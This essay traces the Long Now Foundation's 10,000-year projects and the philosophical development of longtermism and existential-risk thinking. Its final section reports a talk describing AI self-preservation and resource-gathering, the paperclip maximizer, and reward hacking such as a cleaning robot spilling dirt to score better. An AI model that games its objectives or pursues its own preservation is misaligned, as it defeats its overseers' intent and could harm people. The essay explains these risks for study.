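# The Long Now Foundation and the Origins of Longtermism

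## The Long Now Foundation and its ten-thousand-year frame, 1996 to 2003

The Long Now Foundation is a nonprofit cultural institution in San Francisco that encourages people to think, and to take responsibility, on a scale of 10,000 years. A group of technologists, writers and artists founded it in 1996. Its best-known project is a giant mechanical clock inside a mountain in West Texas. Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that making the distant future go better should be one of the main moral priorities of people alive today. It developed within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and it got its name about two decades after Long Now began. Many longtermists work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They have given much of their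 attention to advanced artificial intelligence.

The Long Now Foundation and longtermists both ask living people to care about those who will live thousands of years from now. Long Now, an arts-and-technology foundation in California, came first, but neither that nor the similarity shows that it influenced longtermism, a school of moral philosophy. To judge whether it did, it helps to start with what Long Now's founders proposed.

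### The shrinking future

Danny Hillis spent the 1980s building some of the world's fastest computers at his company, Thinking Machines. He has been working on a 10,000-year clock since 1989, according to the project's website, 10,000 Year Clock. In a 1993 written proposal to friends, quoted by Times Higher Education, he described a mechanical clock on the scale of Stonehenge that would run on seasonal temperature changes, tick once a year, bong once a century and send out a cuckoo every millennium.

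Hillis (1995) explained his reasons publicly two years later in *The Millennium Clock*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*. He complained that the future had been shrinking by one year per year for his entire life. In his childhood, 2001 had seemed remote. By 1995 people still could not see past the millennium, and 2030 was "too far away to even think about". He blamed the three zeros in the date, which gave people a convenient place to stop looking ahead, and a feeling that something enormous was coming. Graphs of population, carbon dioxide, internet addresses and computer memory per dollar all seemed to shoot upwards just after the turn of the century, towards what he called the Singularity, a point past which nobody could understand events. Planning seemed pointless if everything was about to change. Hillis wanted a project that would get people to think beyond the millennium.

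Stewart Brand turned the project into an organisation. Brand had created the *Whole Earth Catalog*, the do-it-yourself handbook of the 1960s counterculture, and later worked as a futurist at Global Business Network, a consultancy where 25 years counted as a very long time. In an interview with Cowen (2022), *Stewart Brand on Starting Things and Staying Curious*, Brand recalled that Hillis had emailed everybody he knew and that only Brand replied. Alexander Rose, the foundation's first employee and later its director, remembers more people being involved. In *How to Create an Institution That Lasts 10,000 Years*, Rose (2019) describes an email list that included the musician Brian Eno, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly and the futurist Peter Schwartz, and says that Brand incorporated the nonprofit, at first under the name Clock Library. The foundation's founding statement, *The Clock and Library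 Projects*, lists Hillis and Brand as co-chairs and Eno as a board member. The foundation now counts Eno as a third cofounder.

Eno supplied the foundation's name and much of its moral argument. In 1978 a rich acquaintance invited him to a party in a multi-million-dollar loft in a run-down part of New York. When he asked the hostess about the neighbourhood, she replied that it was "outside". In *The Big Here and Long Now*, Eno called this living in a Small Here. He noticed that New Yorkers treated time the same way, living in a Short Now where careers rose and crashed in weeks and hardly anyone thought two years ahead. Its opposite, the Long Now, is the recognition that the present moment grows out of the past and is a seed for the future.

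The foundation opposed what it called a "faster/cheaper" habit of mind and promoted "slower/better" thinking. In its account of the Clock, it blames civilization's "pathologically short attention span" on accelerating technology, markets, the electoral calendar and personal multitasking. In this diagnosis of habits and incentives, the foundation assumes that people in the distant future matter and makes little effort to prove it to doubters.

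### Ten thousand years each way

Hillis chose ten thousand years to match the approximate length of the history of human technology. We have fragments of pots that old, he wrote. The Long Now Foundation defines the long now as the last 10,000 years and the next 10,000, and draws it beside two shorter presents: "now", which lasts from yesterday to tomorrow, and "nowadays", which covers three decades. On its timeline, the glaciers retreat around 8000 BCE, farming begins around 7000 BCE and the first cities appear around 4000 BCE.

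The ten-thousand-year figure is a round number, and its archaeological accuracy matters little. Cities are only about 6,000 years old by that timeline, while the foundation mentions pot shards more than 17,000 years old in its own account of the Clock. The founders cared about the symmetry. If the Clock measures a future as long as civilization's past, then we are somewhere in the middle of civilization's story, an assumption the Long Now Foundation calls "an implicit statement of optimism". The foundation does not estimate how long civilization is likely to last.

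The same span is why the foundation's publications write years with five digits, giving the year of its founding as 01996. Rose traces the habit to engineering, since a clock that starts around the year 2000 and runs for 10,000 years must display the year 12,000 and so needs a fifth digit. In *The Foundation*, Brand says the extra zero solves the "deca-millennium bug", the failure of four-digit dates in the year 10,000. The zero is partly a joke, made when programmers were worrying about two-digit dates and the year 2000, but it also makes every date look early.

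### Pace layers

Brand's book *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999) pulled these ideas together, and the foundation describes it as a kind of founding manifesto. Its most widely borrowed idea is "pace layers", a diagram that came out of a conversation between Brand and Eno. While studying buildings, Brand had noticed that their parts change at different speeds, and he came to see civilization the same way. He drew it as six layers, with the fastest on top.

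Fashion changes by the season, and most new fashions disappear. Commerce is next, and turns the few novelties people will pay for into products and firms. Infrastructure (roads, power grids, schools) takes decades to build and to pay for itself. Governance, meaning law and political institutions, changes more slowly still. Culture is below governance, with languages and religions that change over centuries, and nature, with its climates and ecosystems, is at the bottom.

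The fast layers experiment, while the slow layers keep what works and hold the fast ones steady. A shop can open and fail within a year without much harm because the street, contract law and its customers' language all stay the same. A shock to a fast layer therefore tends to fade as it passes to slower ones. Problems arise when one layer forces its speed on another. In Brand's example, if governance and culture let commerce drive nature at a commercial pace, the forests, fisheries and aquifers that support everything else will be lost.

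Brand told Cowen that we pay attention to the fast parts, like fashion and commerce, but "the really slow stuff is where the power is". This claim about leverage gives a reason to prioritize work on culture and institutions over this year's news. The diagram can't be used for calculations, because it has no rates and no way to compare, say, a reform of fisheries law with a new library. Even so, Rose reports seeing British parliamentarians and American officials use it. The foundation's print journal is called *Pace Layers*.

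### What the Clock should do to a visitor

In *Danny Hillis answers frequently asked questions about the 10,000-year clock*, a page from February 2024, Hillis calls such a clock "primarily a work of imagination", though it also involves real engineering. The shaft is 500 feet deep, the bearings are ceramic because metals in slow contact can fuse, and the designers wanted the mechanism to be maintainable with Bronze Age technology. The temperature difference between day and night keeps the pendulum going, and sunlight at noon corrects its drift.

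The clock keeps time continuously, but its dials update only when a visitor winds them. Visitors set out at dawn and climb through rough desert on a route that hides the site as they get closer. Inside the mountain they reach an airlock, where the second door opens only after they shut the first. The dials show the date and time of the last visit. As visitors wind them, the sun, moon and stars move forward to the present, then stay there until the next person comes. Visitors can also wind the chimes, which play ten bells in a new order each time. Ten bells have 3,628,800 possible orders, enough for one a day for about 9,935 years.

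Hillis has always said that the story of the Clock matters more than visiting it. In his 1995 essay, he wrote that the magician Teller had suggested making a convincing documentary about building and hiding the Clock, but never building it. "In a way, Teller is right," Hillis added. He told the San Jose Mercury News in 2002 that the Clock is for us, not for whoever finds it in 10,000 years, and that whether it lasts that long is beside the point. In 2024, he said the reason to build it is that a real clock ticking in a real mountain gives the story weight.

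The first prototype of the clock was running just in time for the millennium. At 8 p.m. on December 31, 1999, the team discovered that one dial would turn the wrong way, and Rose describes a race across the Golden Gate Bridge to make a new shaft. The prototype chimed twice at midnight and now stands in London's Science Museum.

The full-size Clock has taken much longer. Long Now bought a mountaintop in Nevada for it in 1999, and the Texas site began as a place to practise, but the practice clock grew so elaborate that it became the real one. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, pays for it and provided the Texas mountain. Long Now does not own the Clock and has not spent its own funds on building it. The bells first rang in 2022, the same year Brand called the Clock "almost completed". In 2024 Hillis expected it to be fully operational "in the next few years" and had no arrangements for visitors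 to announce. As of September 2026 the Long Now Foundation described it as "still being assembled". After thirty years, the pilgrimage is still mostly a design, and any influence the Clock has had so far has come from its story.

### A key to lost languages

Brand expected that the Clock would attract attention and that a library would follow, serving civilization over the same span. The foundation held conferences on the subject, including one at Stanford in 2000 where it asked librarians to see their collections as parts of a single 10,000-year library. It also started Long Bets, a public register of long-range predictions and wagers.

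The library's main product was the Rosetta Disk, which the Long Now Foundation began in 1999 as an archive for the "recovery" of lost languages in the deep future. Stored information can survive and still be useless. A digital file needs a machine to read it, so the team etched the pages onto nickel as microscopic text and images, which a reader can see with an optical microscope and no computer. Future readers may also not know the language, so the disk carries parallel texts in many languages (about 1,000 by 2017). Someone who understands one can use it to work out others, as scholars did with the Rosetta Stone. Rose calls the disk a language key for any information that survives. The aim is cultural continuity, the survival of knowledge, languages, institutions and habits of care from one generation to the next.

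### From imagination to decisions

Eno gives the fullest explanation of how the foundation's work is supposed to improve the future. He thinks people change the world by first imagining it differently. Once enough of them share a picture, they measure reality against it and begin to act as if it were already coming true. He says slavery ended when free people came to see slaves as fellow humans and it "just stopped feeling right". He wants a similar change in how we see our great-grandchildren and their great-grandchildren, so that ignoring them comes to seem uncivilised. Brand's favourite precedent was the photograph of the whole Earth from space, which he credited with changing how people thought about the environment. The Clock was meant to change how people think about time in the same way, and so lead to better long-range decisions.

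This argument has gaps. Enslaved people could speak, write and revolt, but people who do not yet exist cannot, so the comparison may overstate what sympathy alone can achieve. Icons also change meaning. Brand told Cowen that the whole-Earth picture, once hopeful, is now often used as an image of threat. The evidence that the method works is also thin. Hillis says he often meets people who had never taken 10,000 years seriously before they heard of the Clock. Rose concedes that the foundation's impact is hard to measure, and counts a bestselling novel by Neal Stephenson, which features the idea, among its biggest successes.

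Even if the method works, it leaves open what people with a longer view should do. In a passage quoted by the arts group FoAM, Brand lists things that might lengthen the "now", including charismatic artefacts, very long scientific studies, human life extension, durable institutions, and rewards for slow and responsible behaviour, but he does not rank them. Rose considers whether the money should feed hungry children instead, and answers that the Clock costs about as much as a Hollywood film and would be worth that if it inspired even a few people to take on long projects. He does not try to show that the Clock is a better use of the money than the alternatives, which is the first thing an effective altruist would ask about.

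The founders also do not count future people. Eno writes of descendants and Hillis of a story that will continue after everyone has forgotten him, but neither multiplies the size of future generations by the chance of helping them. The founders do not single out extinction either. Eno feared a new Dark Age, but Brand told an interviewer, in Leyden's *Taking the Really Long View*, that civilizations decline or suddenly end every now and then and that this is normal.

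The group came closest to a ranking in November 2003, when Eno gave the first of Long Now's public talks. According to the foundation's summary of Eno (2003), *The Long Now*, Hillis suspected an unidentified "bug" in how people think about long-term responsibility. Rose suggested collecting cases where a small effort now brings huge benefits in the long run, and the publisher Tim O'Reilly wanted a taxonomy of them. The summary compares the state of the subject to the years before the Royal Society, when people were still fumbling to work out how to do science.

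## How philosophers arrived at longtermism, 1984 to 2026

In 2003, Hillis wondered what "bug" distorts our thinking about long-term responsibility. A few philosophers already had a possible answer, which was that people badly underestimate what would be lost if humanity had no future. Their discussion began in 1984, twelve years before Long Now was founded, and readers can trace it from text to text.

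### What extinction would cost

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nobody disputes that each is worse than the one before, but Parfit was interested in how much worse. He thought the gap between the two wars was much larger than the gap between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild. Most people think the、opposite, because nearly all the deaths fall between peace and the first war. In his doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) describes the loss from extinction as an opportunity cost. On Parfit's view, the greatest part of that loss is the trillions or more people who would never live and everything they might have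 achieved.

This depends on the claim that it can be bad for people never to exist. Some dispute that claim because nobody suffers from missing out on a life they never had. Philosophers who take this objection seriously often hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Parfit was still arguing with them three decades later, when he pointed out that, on such principles, we would do nothing wrong if we all chose to have no children and so ended human history (Parfit 2017). He thought the principles deeply mistaken, but conceded that they are "not obviously mistaken".

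Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher at Oxford, named the danger "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002), and counted a permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. A world tyranny that stopped progress forever would qualify, even if everyone under it lived to old age, but the new Dark Age that Eno feared would not if it eventually ended. Bostrom's "subjective opinion" was that the chance of an existential disaster was at least 25%, and he complained that scholars had done more work on the life of the dung fly than on existential risk. He proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without such a disaster.

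In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) then estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. Including simulated minds running on computers would raise the figure to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

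Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should put safety far ahead of developing technology quickly, even though this argument seems to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and a delay of ten million years uses up only 1% of a billion-year future. Cutting the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of at least ten million years.

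Bostrom also argued that safety would not automatically take priority over everything else on a person-affecting view, which doesn't count people who may never exist. In an extinction, the six billion people alive at the time would lose about 40 years each, which would be terrible but comparable to poverty or disease. If some of them might live long enough to enjoy a settled galaxy, they would even have a reason to want it settled sooner.

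Bostrom's sources on how soon technology might transform human life include a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge in *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine that grew out of Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog*. This link to Brand's world is weak, since it concerns a forecast about technology and not what we owe to future people.

### Beckstead's main thesis

Beckstead combined these pieces into a general argument. His main thesis is that, from a global perspective, what matters most is doing what is best in expectation for the path our descendants take over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. "In expectation" means weighing each possible result by its probability. "From a global perspective" means that he is ranking priorities for the world and leaves open what any one person should do.

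Beckstead calls the world's path a trajectory, and suggests picturing it as a stack of graphs that show wealth, happiness, technology and so on over time. Curing a child's blindness helps the child and may very slightly speed the world along its existing trajectory. Other actions change the trajectory itself. Preventing extinction is the extreme case, but he also mentions the US Constitution, which its framers could easily have written differently and which later generations have found hard to change. He thinks improving education or moral upbringing could have similar effects, though nobody could predict them in detail.

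The argument assumes that a period of history with good lives in it is better than an empty one, that each period adds its value independently of the others, that a period's value does not depend on when it occurs, and that an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value. If all four assumptions hold, a future that lasts a thousand times as long and goes equally well is about a thousand times as valuable.

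Critics can attack any of these, and Beckstead acknowledged a problem with the last. If we always follow expected value, we will prefer a minuscule chance of an infinitely good outcome to any certain finite good. He called this fanaticism, had no solution to it, and advised using our inconsistent principles "tastefully". He claimed only that his thesis could well be true and that thoughtful people gave it too little credence.

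Giving priority to the far future would change ordinary charitable priorities. Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important, other things being equal, than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. The usual humanitarian ranking can change this much when ripple effects on the far future count for more than the benefit to the person helped.

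The thesis also shows how closely this group worked together. Beckstead thanks Parfit, Bostrom and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord for comments, and says that Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, read every chapter. Muehlhauser's interview *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013) describes Beckstead as a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a new research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford.

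### From premises to a priority

MacAskill later reduced the reasoning to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Future people count.
2. There could be a very large number of them.
3. We can make their lives go better.
4. So improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

Most people would accept the premises in some form, but they don't establish how high the priority should be. Longtermists try to establish that with expected value. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives an example in which humanity has only a 0.1% chance of surviving for the billion years that Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people living in each century. Ten million centuries would hold 100 quadrillion people, so a 0.1% chance of survival gives an expected 100 trillion future people. In the example, a $20 billion asteroid defence system cuts the risk of extinction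 this century from one in a million to one in two million. The reduction is one in two million, so the system saves 50 million lives in expectation (100 trillion divided by two million), at $400 each.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimated the value of a different asteroid project, detecting the remaining very large asteroids, and used much lower estimates of the danger. Assuming the same 100 trillion future people, $100 spent on that project saves 0.00003 lives, or one life for more than $3 million. Malaria bednets save a life for about $4,000. Preparing for pandemics comes out slightly less cost-effective than bednets.

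Of the projects Greaves and MacAskill recommend funding now, only AI safety comes out ahead on this cautious count, with 100 lives saved per $100. That figure assumes at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that $1 billion would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how cost-effective AI safety work is. For work on asteroids and pandemics to come out ahead as well, they have to assume a far larger expected population, which requires giving some weight to space settlement or digital minds. Anyone who leaves out those possibilities therefore has to rely on AI safety, the example with the least certain numbers.

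### How AI rose up the list

In 2002 Bostrom ranked possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by probability. He put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. He worried that we might give the wrong goal to a machine much cleverer than us. A machine told to solve a mathematical problem might turn the whole solar system into a calculator and kill the person who asked. But Bostrom also wanted superintelligence to be developed early, because he thought it could help protect us from nanotechnology.

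By 2020 the ranking of risks had changed. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. Fodor (2020), in a critical review, breaks that down into roughly ten percentage points from AI whose goals conflict with ours and another three from engineered pandemics. In a 2019 talk about the book, Ord used the fossil record to put the total natural risk at no more than about one in 10,000 per century. He told Axios in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) that most of our effort should go into risks that humans create. He estimated that the world spent more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe.

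Ord's one in ten estimate for AI is a judgement, because the fossil record contains no evidence about AI. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that he reached it by considering the uncertainty about what form powerful AI would take, when it would arrive, how fast it would improve and how its values might diverge from ours. Ord did not expect every reader to agree with his numbers. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he warns against treating them as precise or completely objective, and says they are meant to show the right order of magnitude.

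AI also ranks high for a philosophical reason. If humanity dies out, a person-affecting philosopher can deny that the missing generations have lost anything. But an AI takeover might leave a large population, perhaps mostly of digital minds, living well or badly under whatever goals the system had. Greaves and MacAskill point out that preventing such a takeover improves lives that will exist either way. Work on AI therefore appeals both to people who share Parfit's view of extinction and to people who reject it.

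### Finding a name

For years this cluster of views had no name. People talked about "x-risk reduction", a jargon term that listeners took to refer only to extinction. It also conflated preventing catastrophes with improving the distant future. Someone might want to prevent a catastrophe this century purely for the sake of people alive now, and someone else might want to improve the distant future by reforming political institutions. Ord was writing *The Precipice* and needed a better term, so he and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith started leading discussions about one. In October 2017 MacAskill proposed "longtermism".

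MacAskill's first definition of longtermism held that the value of what we do today depends most on its effect on the very long-run future. In 2019 he renamed that claim "strong longtermism" and kept the plain word for the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the long run go well. He was thinking of environmentalism, which holds that protecting the environment is important without claiming that nothing else matters as much. He guessed that most people would find the weaker view attractive, while even supporters found the strong one unintuitive. By late 2021 the two definitions differed only in that longtermism called making the long run go well *a* key moral priority and strong longtermism called it *the* key priority.

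He did want to exclude the common practice of discounting future well-being simply because it comes later. Economists typically use a rate of something like 1.5% a year, at which one life today outweighs nearly three million lives a thousand years from now. Someone who discounts like this does care about the distant future, but too little for it ever to affect a decision.

The 2019 proposal also suggested that the "very long-run" future might begin about 1,000 years from now. A strong longtermist would first pick the actions with the best effects after that date, then use nearer effects to choose among them. Greaves and MacAskill later lowered the threshold to 100 years, which makes the thesis easier to satisfy because benefits to people born two or three centuries from now count in its favour.

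### The public case and the problem of prediction

MacAskill took the argument to a wide audience in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He starts with a hiker who drops a glass bottle on a trail. If a child later cuts herself on the pieces, he argues, the harm matters equally whether it happens next week or in a century. He then notes that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. If humanity lasts that long at its current population, 80 trillion people are still to come, ten thousand for every person alive today. The book makes a milder claim than the academic papers. MacAskill lets readers give extra weight to their families and contemporaries, and asks them to agree only that future people matter significantly.

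The third premise is the most vulnerable. We struggle to foresee the effects of a policy ten years out, so it seems hopeless to try to help people thousands of years from now. If the effects of our actions fade or become unpredictable quickly enough, the size of the future is irrelevant.

Greaves and colleagues reply by comparing the world to a golf ball on a windy green. While the ball rolls about, nobody can say where it will be in an hour, but once it drops into a hole, it stays there. Extinction is permanent in the same way, and rule by an immortal AI might be too. We can therefore know that avoiding extinction this century would make a difference in the year 12,000 without predicting what life will be like then, and changing the odds of such a permanent outcome is enough to influence the far future.

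I think this reply works against the claim that all effects fade; it is weaker on whether we know which way we are pushing.

Greaves and MacAskill consider a would-be longtermist in the Middle Ages, who would probably have overlooked science and might have supported spreading Christianity by force. They respond that we can only act on the information we have, and that doing so isn't irrational just because there are possibilities we don't know about. This response defends the medieval longtermist's reasoning but gives little assurance that the results would have been good.

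Survival is also less permanent than extinction, since humanity can avoid one disaster and meet another a century later. Ord said in his talk that we could not survive many centuries at a risk of one in six per century. The enormous future in the calculations will happen only if later generations reduce the risk and keep it low, which Ord calls "existential security". At a risk of one in a million per century, humanity could expect to last about a million centuries, and he believes we can reach that level. Anyone who doubts this has reason to place a much lower value on preventing extinction today.

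### Preparing for advanced AI

MacAskill's recent work deals with decisions that may be only years away. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI that can speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then have very little time to make hard-to-reverse choices about new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy, resources in space and the moral status of digital minds. This argument barely depends on longtermism, since many people alive today would live through the upheaval.

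The distant future matters much more in the essays that followed. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) asks how to improve the futures in which we survive, because we could avoid both extinction and AI takeover and still fall far short of what was possible. If, as Ord estimates, we have a five in six chance of getting through the century, removing all of the risk would raise the expected value of the future by a fifth, while doubling the value of the futures in which we survive would double it. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord offers a way to make such comparisons by drawing humanity's value over time as a curve and measuring the area an action adds beneath it.

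This challenges Bostrom's Maxipok, which treats every outcome without an existential disaster as okay. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research group Forethought, identifies the rule's main defence as a claim called Dichotomy. Dichotomy holds that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or close to one particular, very high value, and that we can help only by shifting the odds between the two. If futures can fall anywhere in between, making a decent future better may be worth as much as preventing a disaster. Most of the people who would benefit would be born centuries from now, if at all, so the argument still depends on the premise about future people that Bostrom needed in 2003.

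## Shared speakers and audiences, 2003 to 2026

Eno's talk in November 2003 opened a monthly series in San Francisco. Brand ran the series and often wrote the summaries himself. It is the natural place to start looking for contact between Long Now and the philosophers behind longtermism, because it ran during the years when they developed and named their view.

The Long Now Foundation's *Seminar List View*, which has 285 past entries and stops in autumn 2024, does not include Bostrom, Beckstead, Ord or MacAskill, but it does include people with related interests. The former astronauts Rusty Schweickart and Ed Lu spoke about asteroid strikes in 2004 and 2013 respectively. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies what makes forecasters accurate, spoke in 2007 and 2015. The writer Sam Harris, who later promoted effective altruism on his podcast, spoke in 2005. Julia Galef, a cofounder of the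 Center for Applied Rationality, a training group with close ties to effective altruism, spoke in 2018.

AI and human extinction still made up little of the programme. I count nine entries whose main subject is machine intelligence or a danger that could wipe out humanity, going by the title, the foundation's summary or the book under discussion. Six are about AI: Bruce Sterling (2004), Ray Kurzweil (2005), Vernor Vinge (2007), John Brockman on his essay collection *Possible Minds* (2019), Ian McEwan on his android novel *Machines Like Me* (2019) and Genevieve Bell on responsible AI (2020). The other three are the two asteroid talks and a 2019 talk by the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Four borderline cases, on bots, robots, a world without people and the future of life in the cosmos, would bring the total to 13, under 5% of all entries. By comparison, Rick Prelinger's evenings of archive film,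 mostly of San Francisco, account for 17 entries.

### The Singularity and the long view

The early AI speakers were invited because the Singularity threatened the foundation's purpose. Hillis had complained in 1995 that people stopped planning when they expected everything to change. In *The Singularity*, chapter 4 of *The Clock of the Long Now*, Brand considered what happens if technology keeps accelerating.

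Bruce Sterling's *The Singularity* (2004) treated the idea mostly as a fantasy. He said that computer networks had sped up wildly but water networks had not, and that the world of 2004 was still intelligible. He thought believers got their runaway curve by never defining "intelligence", much as someone can reach infinity by dividing by zero. The atomic bomb and LSD had also seemed to begin a new era, he said, but the bomb had become one problem among others and LSD had mostly disappeared.

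His evidence was weak. Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularised the Singularity, had said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which implied that the world would still be intelligible in 2004.

Sterling worried about "human cognition becoming industrialized", and he considered how a society might slow a dangerous technology down. It could give its highest scientific honours for restraint, with a "Relinquishment Nobel". It could let commerce ruin the prestige of science, though he thought that would still be dangerous. Or, after losing a few cities, it could accept a world government with intense surveillance. He ended by asking for a motivating picture of what comes next, which is close to what Eno wanted from the Clock.

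A year later, Kurzweil (2005), in *Kurzweil's Law*, told an audience of 650 that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years. If so, the next decade would bring 20 years' worth of change at today's pace, the one after that 40, and the next nine decades together about 10,200. Brand's summary equates the next 90 years with the last 10,000, which understates the claim, because if the rate of progress had always doubled every decade, all past progress would equal only about 20 years' worth at today's pace.

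This is hard to reconcile with the foundation's view that we are in the middle of a 20,000-year story. Brand asked, through Kevin Kelly, whether there was "anything that will or should remain slow". The question drew on the idea of pace layers, in which slow culture and nature steady the faster layers above them. After a long pause, Kurzweil said that even meditation would go quicker, though it might seem slow, but he did not address whether anything should remain slow.

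In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, Vinge (2007) still expected a Singularity within a few decades. Since a Singularity would make long-term thinking impractical, his seminar on long-term thinking considered futures without one. In all of them, software fails to keep up with hardware, huge projects collapse and strong AI never arrives. In one scenario, environmental stress revives nuclear confrontation, a single "bad afternoon" returns humanity to the Stone Age, and the survivors gradually die out. In another, population settles at around three billion and education brings a long golden age. Vinge thought the most likely scenario was a "Wheel of Time", a repeating cycle of catastrophe and recovery.

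Like the longtermists, Vinge treated extinction as something to plan against. He thought it was dangerous for humanity to live only on Earth, and that self-sufficient settlements in space were the best hope of long-term survival. He was much less worried about AI. He expected superintelligent machines to keep humans around as a backup, since humans can function without massive connectivity. Vinge said "about four hours" when Brand asked how long the machines would be clever enough to exterminate humans but not yet wise enough to spare them.

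That answer introduced the danger without any argument about its size. Bostrom had already worried about giving such a machine the wrong goal, and extra wisdom would not help if the machine used it to pursue that goal. The talk did reach people who knew Bostrom's work. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that Bostrom founded with the sociologist James Hughes, publicised it in March 2007 in *Vinge* (2007).

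### Martin Rees

Rees came closest to bringing the longtermists' main argument to Long Now. He was Astronomer Royal and had already written a book on threats to civilization when he gave his first talk, in August 2010. According to *Life's Future in the Cosmos*, Bay Area Science's notice for the event, he put civilization's chances of getting through this century intact at about 50-50. He was estimating something different from Ord, whose one in six sounds far less gloomy. A collapse followed by a recovery would count towards the risk Rees was estimating, but usually not towards Ord's.

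In his talk *Life's Future in the Cosmos*, Rees (2010) explained that the Sun is less than halfway through its life, and that the six billion years to come could produce creatures as far beyond humans as we are beyond microbes. We do not know whether life exists anywhere else. If it doesn't, a disaster on Earth could end all life, so he thought we were responsible for keeping life's possibilities open in this part of the cosmos.

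Parfit and Bostrom had argued for much the same conclusion from the size of the possible future. Rees reached it through astronomy, without a theory of value or a calculation of expected lives. He looked about six billion years ahead, roughly 600,000 times as far as the foundation's 10,000 years.

By the time Rees returned in January 2019, he had cofounded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, as the physicist Sean Carroll said on his podcast *Mindscape*. *Prospects for Humanity* (Rees, 2019) presented his book *On the Future*. The foundation's introduction to the talk drew from his work the lesson that civilization is now the greatest danger to itself. The UK Parliament published another lecture based on the book, in which Rees called this century special because it is the first in 45 million in which one species has the planet's future in its hands. Ten days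 after the San Francisco talk, CSER recommended it to readers in *Lord Martin Rees Long Now Foundation* (2019).

Rees addressed both audiences, and an existential-risk centre referred its readers to a Long Now recording. But he had formed his views on catastrophe before he first spoke at Long Now, so his talks show him bringing ideas there, with no sign that he drew any from it.

### Betting on the future

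Rees also took part in Long Bets, the foundation's public register of predictions. Anyone can publish a prediction there with their reasons. If someone disagrees, they write a counter-argument, both sides put up money, and the money goes to the winner's chosen charity. The subject has to matter to society or science, and a bet must run for at least two years.

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 at stake. In this test, judges hold typed conversations with a machine and with people, and try to tell them apart. The bet requires hours of conversation, so a chatbot that fools somebody for five minutes would not settle it.

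Rees predicted that bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side of the $400 bet. The deadline fell during the Covid-19 pandemic, so the result depends on whether a laboratory accident started the pandemic, which investigators still dispute.

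Effective altruists also want to hold forecasters to account, but they usually want a probability. A bet with equal stakes doesn't show whether someone is 55% or 99% confident. Tetlock's forecasters give percentages on many questions, so anyone can check whether the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Neither method works well for human extinction, the risk longtermists care about most. Nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen, and a single extinction would give no track record. Forecasts of smaller disasters, like the one Rees bet on, are the closest that anyone can score.

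### Contact at the edges

The main series is only part of Long Now's activity, but the four philosophers are also missing from *The Conversations at The Interval*, the foundation's list of smaller talks at its bar from May 2014 to March 2024. Some of those talks covered related subjects. In 2017 Rob Reid discussed a novel featuring "super AI risk" and synthetic biology, and in 2019 Lu argued for mapping millions of uncharted asteroids, partly to protect the Earth. The philosophers are also absent from the talks that the foundation released as podcasts between 2023 and March 2026.

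The clearest overlap was in Boston. Long Now Boston, which describes itself as "organizationally independent but philosophically aligned" with the San Francisco foundation, hosted Richard Mallah and Lucas Perry in October 2018. Both were from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk. Long Now Boston's *The Knife Edge of Value Alignment in AI* (2018) reports that Mallah and Perry told a packed café that AI might determine humanity's long-term future this century.

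Mallah and Perry worked full time on AI risk, a central longtermist concern. They told a Long Now audience that a machine pursuing almost any goal will tend to develop further goals that help with it, such as preserving itself and gathering resources. Their example was Bostrom's imaginary paperclip maximizer, an AI that might come to treat human bodies as raw material. They also described reward hacking, in which a system meets its target in a way its programmers never intended. For example, a cleaning robot could score better by first pouring dirt on the floor.

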